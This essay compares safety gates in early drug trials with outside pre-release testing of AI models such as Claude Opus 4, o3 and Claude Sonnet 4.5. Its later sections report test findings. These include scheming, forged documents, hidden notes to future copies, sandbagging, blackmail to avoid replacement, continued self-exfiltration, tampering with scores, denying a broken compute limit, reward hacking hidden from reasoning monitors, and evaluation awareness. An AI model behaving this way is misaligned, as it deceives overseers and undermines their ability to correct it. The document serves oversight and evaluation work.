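Sims's own figure is 90%, because some of the antibody is used up as it binds. That may be a reasonable starting point for a drug that blocks a receptor, but Sims suggests staying below 10% for one that stimulates immune cells. This would mean a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. TeGenero had derived TGN1412 from a mouse antibody that made human T cells multiply in the laboratory at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in a man's plasma takes 0.25 mg, or about 0.003 mg/kg. A scientific journal had published the experiment in 2003, three years before the trial.

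These are estimates. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later measured the binding directly and found that the trial's dose would have occupied about 45% to 80% of the receptors, which is somewhat less than calculated but still several times Sims's limit.

Under guidance the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued in 2007, sponsors of higher-risk drugs base the first human dose on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. They estimate the MABEL from human cells, binding data and animal studies, and use either that dose or the one from the traditional method, whichever is lower. Sims warns that there is no simple formula and that each drug needs its own judgement.

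The Duff group also addressed the ten-minute intervals. It recommended that in trials of this type, one person should receive the first dose and investigators should wait long enough for a reaction to appear before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The wait protects the other volunteers even when every prediction about the drug is wrong. This was one of 22 recommendations in the group's final report (Day 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

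The same antibody later returned to trials as TAB08. Its first new trial, in 2013, caused no adverse effects, and by late 2015 patients with rheumatoid arthritis were taking it, according to BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015). People could therefore take the drug safely under other conditions, so a better gate would not have had to ban it.

A careful first dose solves only part of the problem because, as Sims points out, investigators who raise the dose step by step will eventually reach the range where the drug acts, however low they start.

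### BIA 10-2474 (Rennes, 2016)

The trial in Rennes went wrong at a late step. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial was developing the drug mainly for nerve pain, and the French contract company Biotrial ran the trial. Other companies had already tested similar drugs in people. Several had been ineffective, but none had caused brain damage.

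Two French inquiries found in 2016 that the trial's plan complied with the rules. Government inspectors conducted one (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation d'un essai clinique*), and a panel of outside scientists convened by the French medicines agency, ANSM, conducted the other (ANSM, 2016, *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee*).

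The first part of the trial tested single doses from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. The cautious starting dose was about a 400th of the amount that animal studies suggested people could tolerate. In each group of eight, one volunteer on the drug and one on placebo went before the other six. Nobody was seriously harmed. In the second part, groups of eight took the drug or a placebo every day for ten days, at planned daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg. This time, all the members of a group took their capsules together.

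ANSM's committee criticised the plan for raising the dose on several grounds:

- Animal data had suggested that 10 to 40 mg would be needed to block FAAH completely in people. In the volunteers, 5 mg was nearly enough. Bial and Biotrial did not revise the plan, so they went on to doses at which extra drug could only act on something else.
- The dose had doubled at each step up to 20 mg. It then rose two and a half times, to 50 mg, when common sense called for smaller steps near the top.
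- When the 50 mg group started, the latest available measurements of the drug in volunteers' blood came from the 10 mg group. From 20 mg upwards, the body's exposure to the drug was growing faster than the dose, which the results from the 20 mg group might have revealed.

The 50 mg group took its first capsules on January 6, 2016. On January 10, after the fifth dose, one man became ill. He saw a doctor four times that day and went to hospital in the evening. Biotrial gave the others their sixth dose at eight the next morning. By then the sick man had been in hospital for more than ten hours, and nobody at Biotrial had asked how he was. D'Autume and Duhamel found that if the staff had called the hospital, they would have learned that his condition had worsened in the early morning.

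Biotrial stopped the dosing later that Monday. The man who fell ill first was brain-dead within three days of his first symptoms. The other five volunteers on the drug also went to hospital. Two had serious neurological symptoms and still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital. Two had milder symptoms and recovered, and one had no symptoms. The two men on placebo were unharmed.

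Nobody knows how much damage the sixth dose did. The man who died had taken only five, and the others had also taken five by Sunday night, so stopping then might not have spared them. But on Monday morning Biotrial had no grounds for assuming that another dose was safe, and it could easily have found out more.

The two inquiries differ on what Biotrial believed. ANSM's committee inferred from the Monday dose that the company did not at first suspect the drug. D'Autume and Duhamel write that Biotrial had accepted a possible link when the man went to hospital, which makes the decision to continue harder to defend. Biotrial maintained that it had followed international regulations and its own procedures at every stage, according to RAPS's *ANSM committee delves into nitty gritty*.

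### Stopping rules at Rennes

The written plan gave Biotrial's staff little help that night. It called for pausing dose increases if at least half of a group had "severe" effects, meaning effects that kept them from their daily activities, but it set no threshold for "serious" events, those that threaten someone's life or put them in hospital. Above all, d'Autume and Duhamel found, the plan covered only the move from one dose to the next. It had no rule for when to stop dosing a group already taking the drug, or for when staff could look up which of its members were on placebo.

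The inspectors still held Biotrial responsible, because its duty to protect the volunteers did not depend on the protocol. They named three major failings. Biotrial did not find out how the man was before it continued dosing. It did not tell the other volunteers what had happened or ask whether they still consented, as French law requires. And Biotrial and Bial informed the authorities only on January 14, three days after they had stopped dosing.

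ANSM's committee described the trial as "more in the rules than in the mind". It wanted investigators to adjust doses to what they learned from earlier volunteers, to have blood results from the next lower dose group before raising the dose, and to stagger repeated doses in the same way as single ones. EMA revised its guidance the following year. According to EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), the new version covers criteria for stopping a study, continuous review of incoming data and rules for moving to the next dose. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* also has sections on precautions between one volunteer and the next.

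Gaps in the evidence also contributed to the failure at Rennes. Bial had run an unusually large set of animal studies, in four species, and the committee found nothing in them that should have ruled out human testing. But Bial had tested the drug against only a handful of enzymes besides FAAH. In those tests, it affected other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH. For a similar Pfizer drug, which had been tested far more widely, the ratio was about 14,000. The committee thought that BIA 10-2474 had most likely built up in the brain and bound to something other than its target. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review, reports that American and European regulators later came to a similar view, and that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without such effects.

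Bial's investigator's brochure was also poor. ANSM's committee found mistranslations and wrongly copied figures in it. One chart of pain relief in mice left out the results for gabapentin, an established drug that had worked clearly better than Bial's. Fewer than two of the 63 pages on laboratory and animal work dealt with whether the drug relieved pain. Everyone involved had a brochure, so the trial would have passed a checklist that asked only whether one existed.

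After the death, the FDA put trials of all FAAH blockers on hold. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* describes one of these trials, a study of social anxiety in the United States, Canada and Australia that was paused from January to December 2016. In hindsight the hold stopped safe drugs as well as the dangerous one, but in January 2016 nobody could tell which were safe.

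### When stopping at once is too late

Even stopping a trial promptly may not protect patients if the harm takes a long time to appear. In 1993, patients with hepatitis B were taking the antiviral drug fialuridine in a phase 2 trial run by the US National Institutes of Health. Animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and in a pilot study 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks with no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the new trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The doctors took everyone off the drug, but seven more patients later developed severe liver damage, Attarwala reports. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with transplants.

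*Beyond Body Weight* attributes fialuridine's toxicity in people to a transport protein that carries the drug into human mitochondria and that the test animals lacked. The length of treatment also seems to have mattered. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks with hepatitis, the animals began to lose weight and show the same kind of cell damage at about the twelfth week. A one-month study would have missed this, and the two-to-four-week pilot in people was also too short to detect it.

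### Phase 3 without good phase 2 evidence

When a company or university skips a step, the result is usually less dramatic. It runs a large, expensive trial of a drug that nobody has properly tested for effectiveness, and the drug does not work.

*Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* reviewed failed randomised phase 3 trials of cancer drugs. Of these, 42% had no phase 2 evidence, only 28% followed a positive phase 2 trial, and nearly 14% went ahead after a negative one. University and industry sponsors did this about equally often, though apparently for different reasons. Small companies can earn payments when a drug moves from phase 2 to phase 3, and four of five industry trials highlighted in the analysis involved a drug that a larger company had bought or licensed from a small one. Academic researchers tended to believe that the drug would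 work in patients with a particular biological marker.

Overall, the experimental drugs did not shorten patients' survival in these trials. In 46% of the trials, survival tended to be worse with the drug, and the combined increase in deaths across those trials was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of harm, because pooling only the trials with worse survival will always show worse survival.

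The analysis behind the 42% figure included only failed trials, so it doesn't show whether skipping phase 2 makes failure more likely. That depends on how many successful trials also skipped it. Suppose there were 100 failures and 100 successes. If 42 of the successes also had no phase 2 evidence, trials that skipped the phase would have failed at the same rate as the rest. If only 10 did, 42 of the 52 trials without phase 2 evidence would have failed, or 81%, compared with 39% of the others.

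Even a full count of successes and failures would be hard to interpret, because sponsors choose which drugs skip phase 2. They may choose a drug with a striking early result, or a familiar drug in a new use, and such drugs could do well for reasons unrelated to the missing trial. They may also skip the trial because they are short of money or time. Drugs that reach phase 3 by the normal route have mostly had a positive phase 2 trial, and some of those results were luck. *Combined assessment of early and late-phase outcomes in orphan drug development* warns that combining the results of the two phases afterwards can therefore bias the overall result. Planning from the start to analyse both phases together avoids this problem.

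Phase 2 results don't always make clear whether a drug has passed. Moxifloxacin, an antibiotic tested as part of a tuberculosis treatment, had both positive and negative phase 2 results. *Accumulating Evidence and Research Organization (AERO) model*, which proposes a way to map such evidence, shows how the same record could justify different next steps. Some drug combinations had lowered moxifloxacin levels in patients' blood, which was a reason to return to phase 1. The phase 2 trials had also differed in design, so another rigorous trial might have resolved the conflicting results. The number of positive results needed depends on the purpose of phase 2. If it is meant to let very few treatments through, researchers might demand two positive trials for every negative one. A looser standard makes sense if the greater worry is discarding a useful drug.

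A sponsor may have good reason to skip phase 2 if it already has much of the information the phase would provide. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure*, a position paper by heart specialists, accepts that the phase may be unnecessary when doctors already know well how safe the drug is and what dose to use. The paper also cautions that phase 2 trials are often small and short, and may measure a stand-in for the outcome patients care about, so even a good one cannot guarantee success.

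Cancer drug developers now routinely skip phase 2. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *From bench to bedside*, describe how developers try a drug on small groups of patients with different tumours, without a comparison group, and take it straight to phase 3 if the results look promising. This is riskier now that standard treatment has improved greatly over the past decade, because shrinking tumours in a few patients does not show that a new drug is better than the treatment they would otherwise have received. Chen, who works at the drug company Merck, and Zhang favour combining phases 2 and 3 in a single trial, which saves time and still lets developers check whether the drug works before they commit to the full number of patients.

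## Claude Opus 4: an outside test of a model with a known fault

Outside testers of an AI model can also start at the wrong moment, when the version they receive has a fault that colours much of what they see. This happened with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in May 2025. Before the release, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for deception and sabotage in an early checkpoint, which it calls a snapshot. Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic blamed most of the bad behaviour on a fault that its own staff had also seen. It repaired the model and released a later version, without results from Apollo's tests on that version. The account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model.)

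### Apollo's findings

Apollo tested the snapshot for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. The tests put the snapshot in invented situations where deceiving people could help it reach a goal. Most of them used a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything) with an instruction to pursue its goal "at any cost".

The snapshot schemed much more readily than any model Apollo had studied before, and it took more initiative. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading computer worms. It sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

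Some findings were more reassuring. The worms and forgeries would probably have failed, and the snapshot was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were. Apollo did not think it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally" because of how often it deceived people when deception was useful. The advice against internal deployment meant that Anthropic's own engineers should not use the snapshot in their everyday work either.

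### The missing dataset

Anthropic's staff found that early versions of the model often obeyed harmful system prompts, even extreme ones. One snapshot, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In other simulations, candidate versions helped a novice buy stolen identities and gave advice on making bombs.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had left a dataset out of the model's finetuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. This was the only finetuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic does not think the omission was the sole cause, and it had to change the training in several ways to bring the behaviour under control.

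It then measured the result. In one test, the system prompt asked the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. To make the final model obey a harmful system prompt, a tester generally also had to write the start of its answers, usually on every turn and often using specialist knowledge that a typical user would lack.

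Anthropic could have caught the missing dataset with less effort by comparing the training data with a list of what should have been included. Drug regulators expect a check of this kind before any volunteer takes a drug, when the sponsor must show what is in a batch and how it checks each batch. A similar check on training data would be easy to add to the readiness criteria for AI models, although it would have removed only part of the problem here.

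It is also unclear whether a rule that developers must fix known faults before outsiders start would have helped in this case, because such a rule cannot protect testers from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic's account gives no dates for the discoveries, so we don't know whether Anthropic or Apollo knew about the fault when Anthropic handed over the snapshot.

### No results from the same tests on the final model

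Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen in the snapshot, and that the model's excessive obedience explained them "largely but not entirely". This is plausible, because a model that obeys system prompts too readily will probably lie if the prompt tells it to reach a goal at any cost and lying helps.

Anthropic also had reservations about the tests. None used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and artificial details, such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to judge how the model would act in real life. Anthropic still found the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

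Another possible explanation is that the model had become more inclined to deceive, whatever its instructions. Both explanations fit what Apollo saw, but testers could distinguish between them by giving the faulty snapshot milder prompts or giving the repaired model Apollo's original prompts. If the repaired model behaved well under those prompts, obedience was probably the main cause. If it still deceived people, Anthropic would need to look for another fault.

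Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied largely on its own automated audits, in which an AI system plays the user and probes the model in invented scenarios, some similar to Apollo's. On this basis, it believed the final model's behaviour in such scenarios was "roughly in line with other deployed models".

Its other results make this harder to take on trust. In one test, Anthropic gave the model access to invented company emails, which revealed that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, the final Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as the only alternative to accepting replacement, and it found such extreme behaviour rare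 and difficult to provoke in general. But in this scenario the final model attempted blackmail more often than earlier models did.

Anthropic already tested more strictly for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It generally repeated every test on each snapshot, including the release candidate, and compiled the scores from all of them, because some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity. Apollo's deception tests were not repeated in this way. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested Opus 4 before its release, but they concentrated on weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous abilities, so their work did not make up for the missing deception tests.

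Apollo had advised against deploying the early snapshot, and Anthropic released a different version, so it did not formally overrule Apollo. Anthropic's policy required it to consult outside experts but not to obtain their approval.

### How an obvious fault can hide others

One reader of the system card, who had taken part in audits of IT systems, objected to this way of handling the result. In those audits, the company fixed any problem the auditors found and worked out why it arose. The auditors then checked that the problem was gone and that the fix had not caused new ones. If they had found only easy problems the first time, the company could not fix those and then claim that the system had passed, because the auditors might have missed harder problems while the easy ones took up their time.

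The masking argument is that an obvious fault takes up testers' time, because they have to read, sort and report the runs it affects, and makes their other findings hard to interpret. Suppose the snapshot hides a note for a future copy of itself. It may be following its prompt too eagerly, or it may have a separate tendency to resist its developers that happened to appear in the same run. Testers who know about the fault may attribute the note to it in either case, and so dismiss a problem that will remain after the fault is fixed.

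The Opus 4 case supports the point about interpretation. Anthropic attributed Apollo's results "largely but not entirely" to the fault and did not explain the rest. The evidence on time is weaker. Anthropic does not describe how Apollo spent its hours, and Apollo clearly looked beyond the fault's obvious effects. For example, it found that the snapshot was unusually poor at sabotaging other models, which has no obvious connection with obeying prompts.

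A fault in the software around a model can have the same effect. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of an exercise in which expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which was not necessarily the model's fault, so the low scores are hard to read as a measure of what the model can do.

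### Why an early test was still worth having

Waiting for a model without the fault would also have had drawbacks. Apollo's test gave Anthropic outside confirmation of a serious problem while there was still time to act on it. Without the test, the public would have had only the company's own description of how the early model behaved. It is less clear how much the test contributed to the repair, since Anthropic's staff had already seen similar behaviour.

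Anthropic discovered a related fault late. In some tests, it used the system prompt to tell the model that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers without permission and should carry on, and the model generally did. Anthropic considers this another form of excessive obedience, here to instructions from an earlier copy of the model. Ordinary training had done little to discourage the behaviour. Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company did not see this as an immediate threat because it trusted its security and the model rarely started such an attempt by itself.

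Early testing also has limits. The earliest snapshots of Opus 4 were often incoherent and behaved differently from one run to the next. When Anthropic tried to get them to state their goals, the answers ranged from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. The final model usually stated only harmless goals. Outsiders who had spent a week recording the early answers would have learned little about the released model.

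In the discussion of the card, another reader defended Anthropic, arguing that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so the company could reasonably repair the fault as well as it could and publish what it had learned. This reader thought Anthropic would need outsiders to check the repair before release only when models became more dangerous. The reader with the auditing experience agreed that releasing Opus 4 was very unlikely to be catastrophic, but thought a second outside assessment would have been worth nearly as much as the first.

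Both positions are compatible with an early test. The masking argument is a stronger reason to tell testers about the fault and save some of their time for a later version than to delay their access until the developer has fixed the fault. Testers who know about a fault can also work around it. Apollo, for example, could have spent some of its time on prompts that did not trigger the excessive obedience.

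### A repair that changed only the words

A rule that requires known failures to be fixed also has to define "fixed". An accident at Google shows that a change in training can make a problem less visible without reducing it.

Models in training sometimes earn reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a programming model might change a test that its code fails. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is planning a shortcut. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for what it wrote there.

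Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the training, features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, even though words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

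A rough calculation combines the last two figures. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a given amount of work at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to their number:

Unmentioned shortcuts at the start: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11

Unmentioned shortcuts at the end: 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

The shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Counting words would have made the results look much better than they were.

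Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the silence about hacking. But this evidence comes from one small run, and larger models might react differently.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such results. If a developer penalises only the violations it detects, training can favour those it misses. Suppose a shortcut earns a model 10 extra points, and the penalty for being caught is 20. If the developer catches 60% of shortcuts, each one lowers the model's score by 2 points on average (10 − 0.6 × 20). If the model learns to hide them so that only 40% are caught, each one raises its score by 2 points on average (10 − 0.4 × 20). The model can therefore improve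 its score either by giving up shortcuts or by hiding them better.

To show that it has fixed a fault, a developer should therefore measure the model's behavior with the same test before and after the repair. Anthropic did this with its medical app test, comparing how often early snapshots and the final model went along with the fraud. The evidence would be stronger if the test had not been used in the repair, because training can teach a model to pass the tests its developer tracks. Outside testers are well placed to supply such independent tests, as long as they keep some private.

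Sometimes a fault also makes a test unusable. An early checkpoint of Opus 4 occasionally referred to Jones Foods, an invented chicken company from one of Anthropic's own experiments on AI deception. About 150,000 transcripts from the experiment were public and had ended up in the model's training data without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional. Anthropic trained the model to answer the experiment's prompts as an older Claude model had, which removed most but not all of the references. Even so, Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. Outside testers need to know about faults like this even after a repair, or they may spend days on a test that the developer already knows is unreliable.

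### Which version outsiders tested in late 2026

Outsiders still sometimes test one version of a model while the public gets a later one. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 2026. Anthropic released the model on November 9, the date of its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card included METR's summary, with conclusions reached nearly seven weeks before the release. METR explains that another of its reports calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", but its conclusions refer to the model as Claude Mythos 5.2, so a hurried reader could easily take them for findings about the released version.

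Later training affects some findings more than others. METR judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, and further training would probably not undo that. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Later training could overturn a negative conclusion like this. Findings about how a model tends to behave are the least durable, because a few weeks of finetuning can make the behaviour better or worse, as it did with Opus 4's obedience to harmful prompts.

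METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access to the previous model, Mythos 5.1, and could read the model's reasoning during that time. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment but does not identify the version METR tested. Readers need that detail to judge how far the agreement covers the model on sale.

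A developer could close most of this gap without repeating the whole outside test. It could name the snapshot that was tested, list the important changes since then, and have the testers return to the parts that produced the worst results and rerun them on the release candidate. For Opus 4, this would have meant running Apollo's deception scenarios again with the same prompts, which should have taken much less work than the first run because the scenarios already existed. Good results would still need careful reading, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises this problem about Mythos 5.2.

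## Models tested in days: GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

External testers often don't have enough days to retest a model after it has been fixed. When developers or evaluators have disclosed the length of an external test of a frontier model, it has usually been one to three weeks, and sometimes less than a week. Many of these tests also ended only days before release, which left the developer little time to act on the results.

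### GPT-4o (May 2024)

OpenAI tested GPT-4o in two ways, with very different amounts of time for each. External red teamers worked on a series of snapshots from early March until late June 2024, which gave them about two and a half months before the launch on May 13. How long each person had access is not public. The dates come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of disclosed testing times.

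The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, in one week. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new protocol for such risks. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressure to hurry so the company could meet a launch date its leaders had set, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

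A member of the team that ran the tests gave the Post a milder account, saying a week was enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had prepared by holding dry runs and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

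The fallback was probably the most valuable of these precautions, because the company would not have to choose between safety and its launch date if it got a bad result in the final week. Dry runs help testers finish planned tests quickly, but they do not leave time to investigate unexpected results.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, which may be why the red teaming continued for six weeks after the launch. The story is mostly about OpenAI's own tests, so it does not show that outsiders had only a week with GPT-4o.

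### o3 (April 2025)

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or third-party testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some evaluators had less than a week, which one current tester called reckless. By contrast, GPT-4 was tested for six months, and some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

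OpenAI's published figures are higher for at least one tester. According to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days. Chen notes that METR itself wrote of "only three weeks". Both accounts could be true if METR had two or three weeks and other testers had a few days. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because six months of testing overall does not mean that each tester had six months. For GPT-4's outside experts, Chen found only that OpenAI began recruiting them about seven months before launch.

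Even in 15 days, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all task attempts. On one task, making a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that its code appeared almost instantaneous. Apollo Research, which also tested the models, gave one of them a computing budget of 100 credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later denied it.

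METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but such behaviour might not show in the model's outputs. OpenAI's summary suggests that detecting it reliably will probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning. More days with the same access would not have solved that problem.

METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3. OpenAI's outside assessors also received the final launch candidates, but METR's 15 days don't show how long anyone had with those. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI responded that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. If so, METR's results would apply to the released model, but readers had to rely on the company's claim.

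Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had saved time. Automation can speed up tests that already exist, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but it would help less with discoveries like those made late in GPT-4's testing, if testers made them by exploring the model.

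### Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025. UK AISI had received a snapshot of the model on September 22, and Apollo also tested a snapshot. According to Charnock and colleagues, each group had less than a week. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that both groups sent their summaries "on fairly short notice", and both groups describe their work as preliminary.

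UK AISI built its tests partly on a tool and a scenario from Anthropic. This must have saved time, but tests based on a developer's own material are more likely to miss the same problems the developer missed. When the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot learned that it would be replaced, it tried to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Claude Opus 4.1. It also said unprompted that it was being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% and 1.6% for the older models.

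This evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, made Apollo's results hard to interpret. The snapshot never used strategic deception in Apollo's tests, while comparison models did so up to 12% of the time, depending on the task. But it referred unambiguously to being in a test 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, it was more honest when its reasoning showed this awareness. Apollo could not rule out that the model deceived less partly because it recognised the tests.

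Investigators would need new, more realistic scenarios to find out, and those take time to write and test. But Apollo did not blame the short window, and evaluation awareness would be a difficult problem even with a month of access.

An advantage of the late start was that Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots and the released model on anything that it or the outside testers had studied, so it expected the testers' findings to be reasonably representative. By contrast, Apollo's earlier results on Claude Opus 4 came from a snapshot that Anthropic later changed substantially.

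### Testing times for other models

Chen's compilation includes these testing windows for models released up to April 2026. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
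| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
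| | | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Even METR's three weeks on GPT-5 were less than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most such evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

Chen warns that the list may not represent the industry, because many developers commissioned outside tests without disclosing how long they took. He adds that the versions outsiders tested may have differed meaningfully from the released ones, and that a tester who gets access seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test. Apollo, for instance, received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release but indicated that its real testing window was shorter. Chen also says that Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and that he spot-checked and corrected it.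 He advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents.

OpenAI also reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. This is another reason to read the public record with caution, although METR's "only three weeks" suggests that evaluators can at least hint that they were short of time.

### What testers cannot do in a week

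A team with a week can run the tests it already has, but tests designed for a particular model take longer. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which by its own estimates is enough time for its lightest tier of automated tests but not its standard tier.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. This is the clearest case of an evaluator giving up on a finding for lack of time. Giving no assessment was more honest than giving a hurried one, which readers might have mistaken for a clean result, but it left the public without a formal opinion from a group that specialises in detecting scheming.

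Faults in the test set-up also use up time. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the interface that supplied summaries of the model's reasoning did not work consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI intended to rely on such summaries to monitor the model during cyber tests. Testers who find a fault like this on the third day of a week-long test must either report it, wait for the developer to fix it and start again, or work without the missing data.

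Reruns are important because a striking result may rest on only a few attempts. METR found tampering in 5 of 24 runs (21%), but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 40% (a 95% confidence interval). The same proportion in a larger sample, 20 of 96 runs, would narrow this to roughly 14% to 30%. Rarer behaviour is easy to miss altogether. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, testers who do 100 runs have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%.

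After an external test, a developer needs time to fix any faults and have the fixes checked. METR's evaluation of o1-preview ended on September 9, 2024, three days before OpenAI launched the model. If METR had found a serious fault on the last day, OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model, tested it internally and returned it to METR without postponing the launch.

### Why developers keep outside tests short

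Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release. External testers who get access a month early may therefore spend that month on a version that nobody else will use. Waiting for the final version avoids this, but every extra week of testing then delays the launch. The Decoder, citing people who spoke to the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

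Outside tests also take up the developer's staff time. For o3, OpenAI gave METR some internal results and helped METR interpret the results of its own tests. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may have few people experienced in setting up secure access, and that they may be busy. They suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and follow common standards, so that developers and testers spend less time negotiating terms. These measures could free some days for testing without delaying the release.

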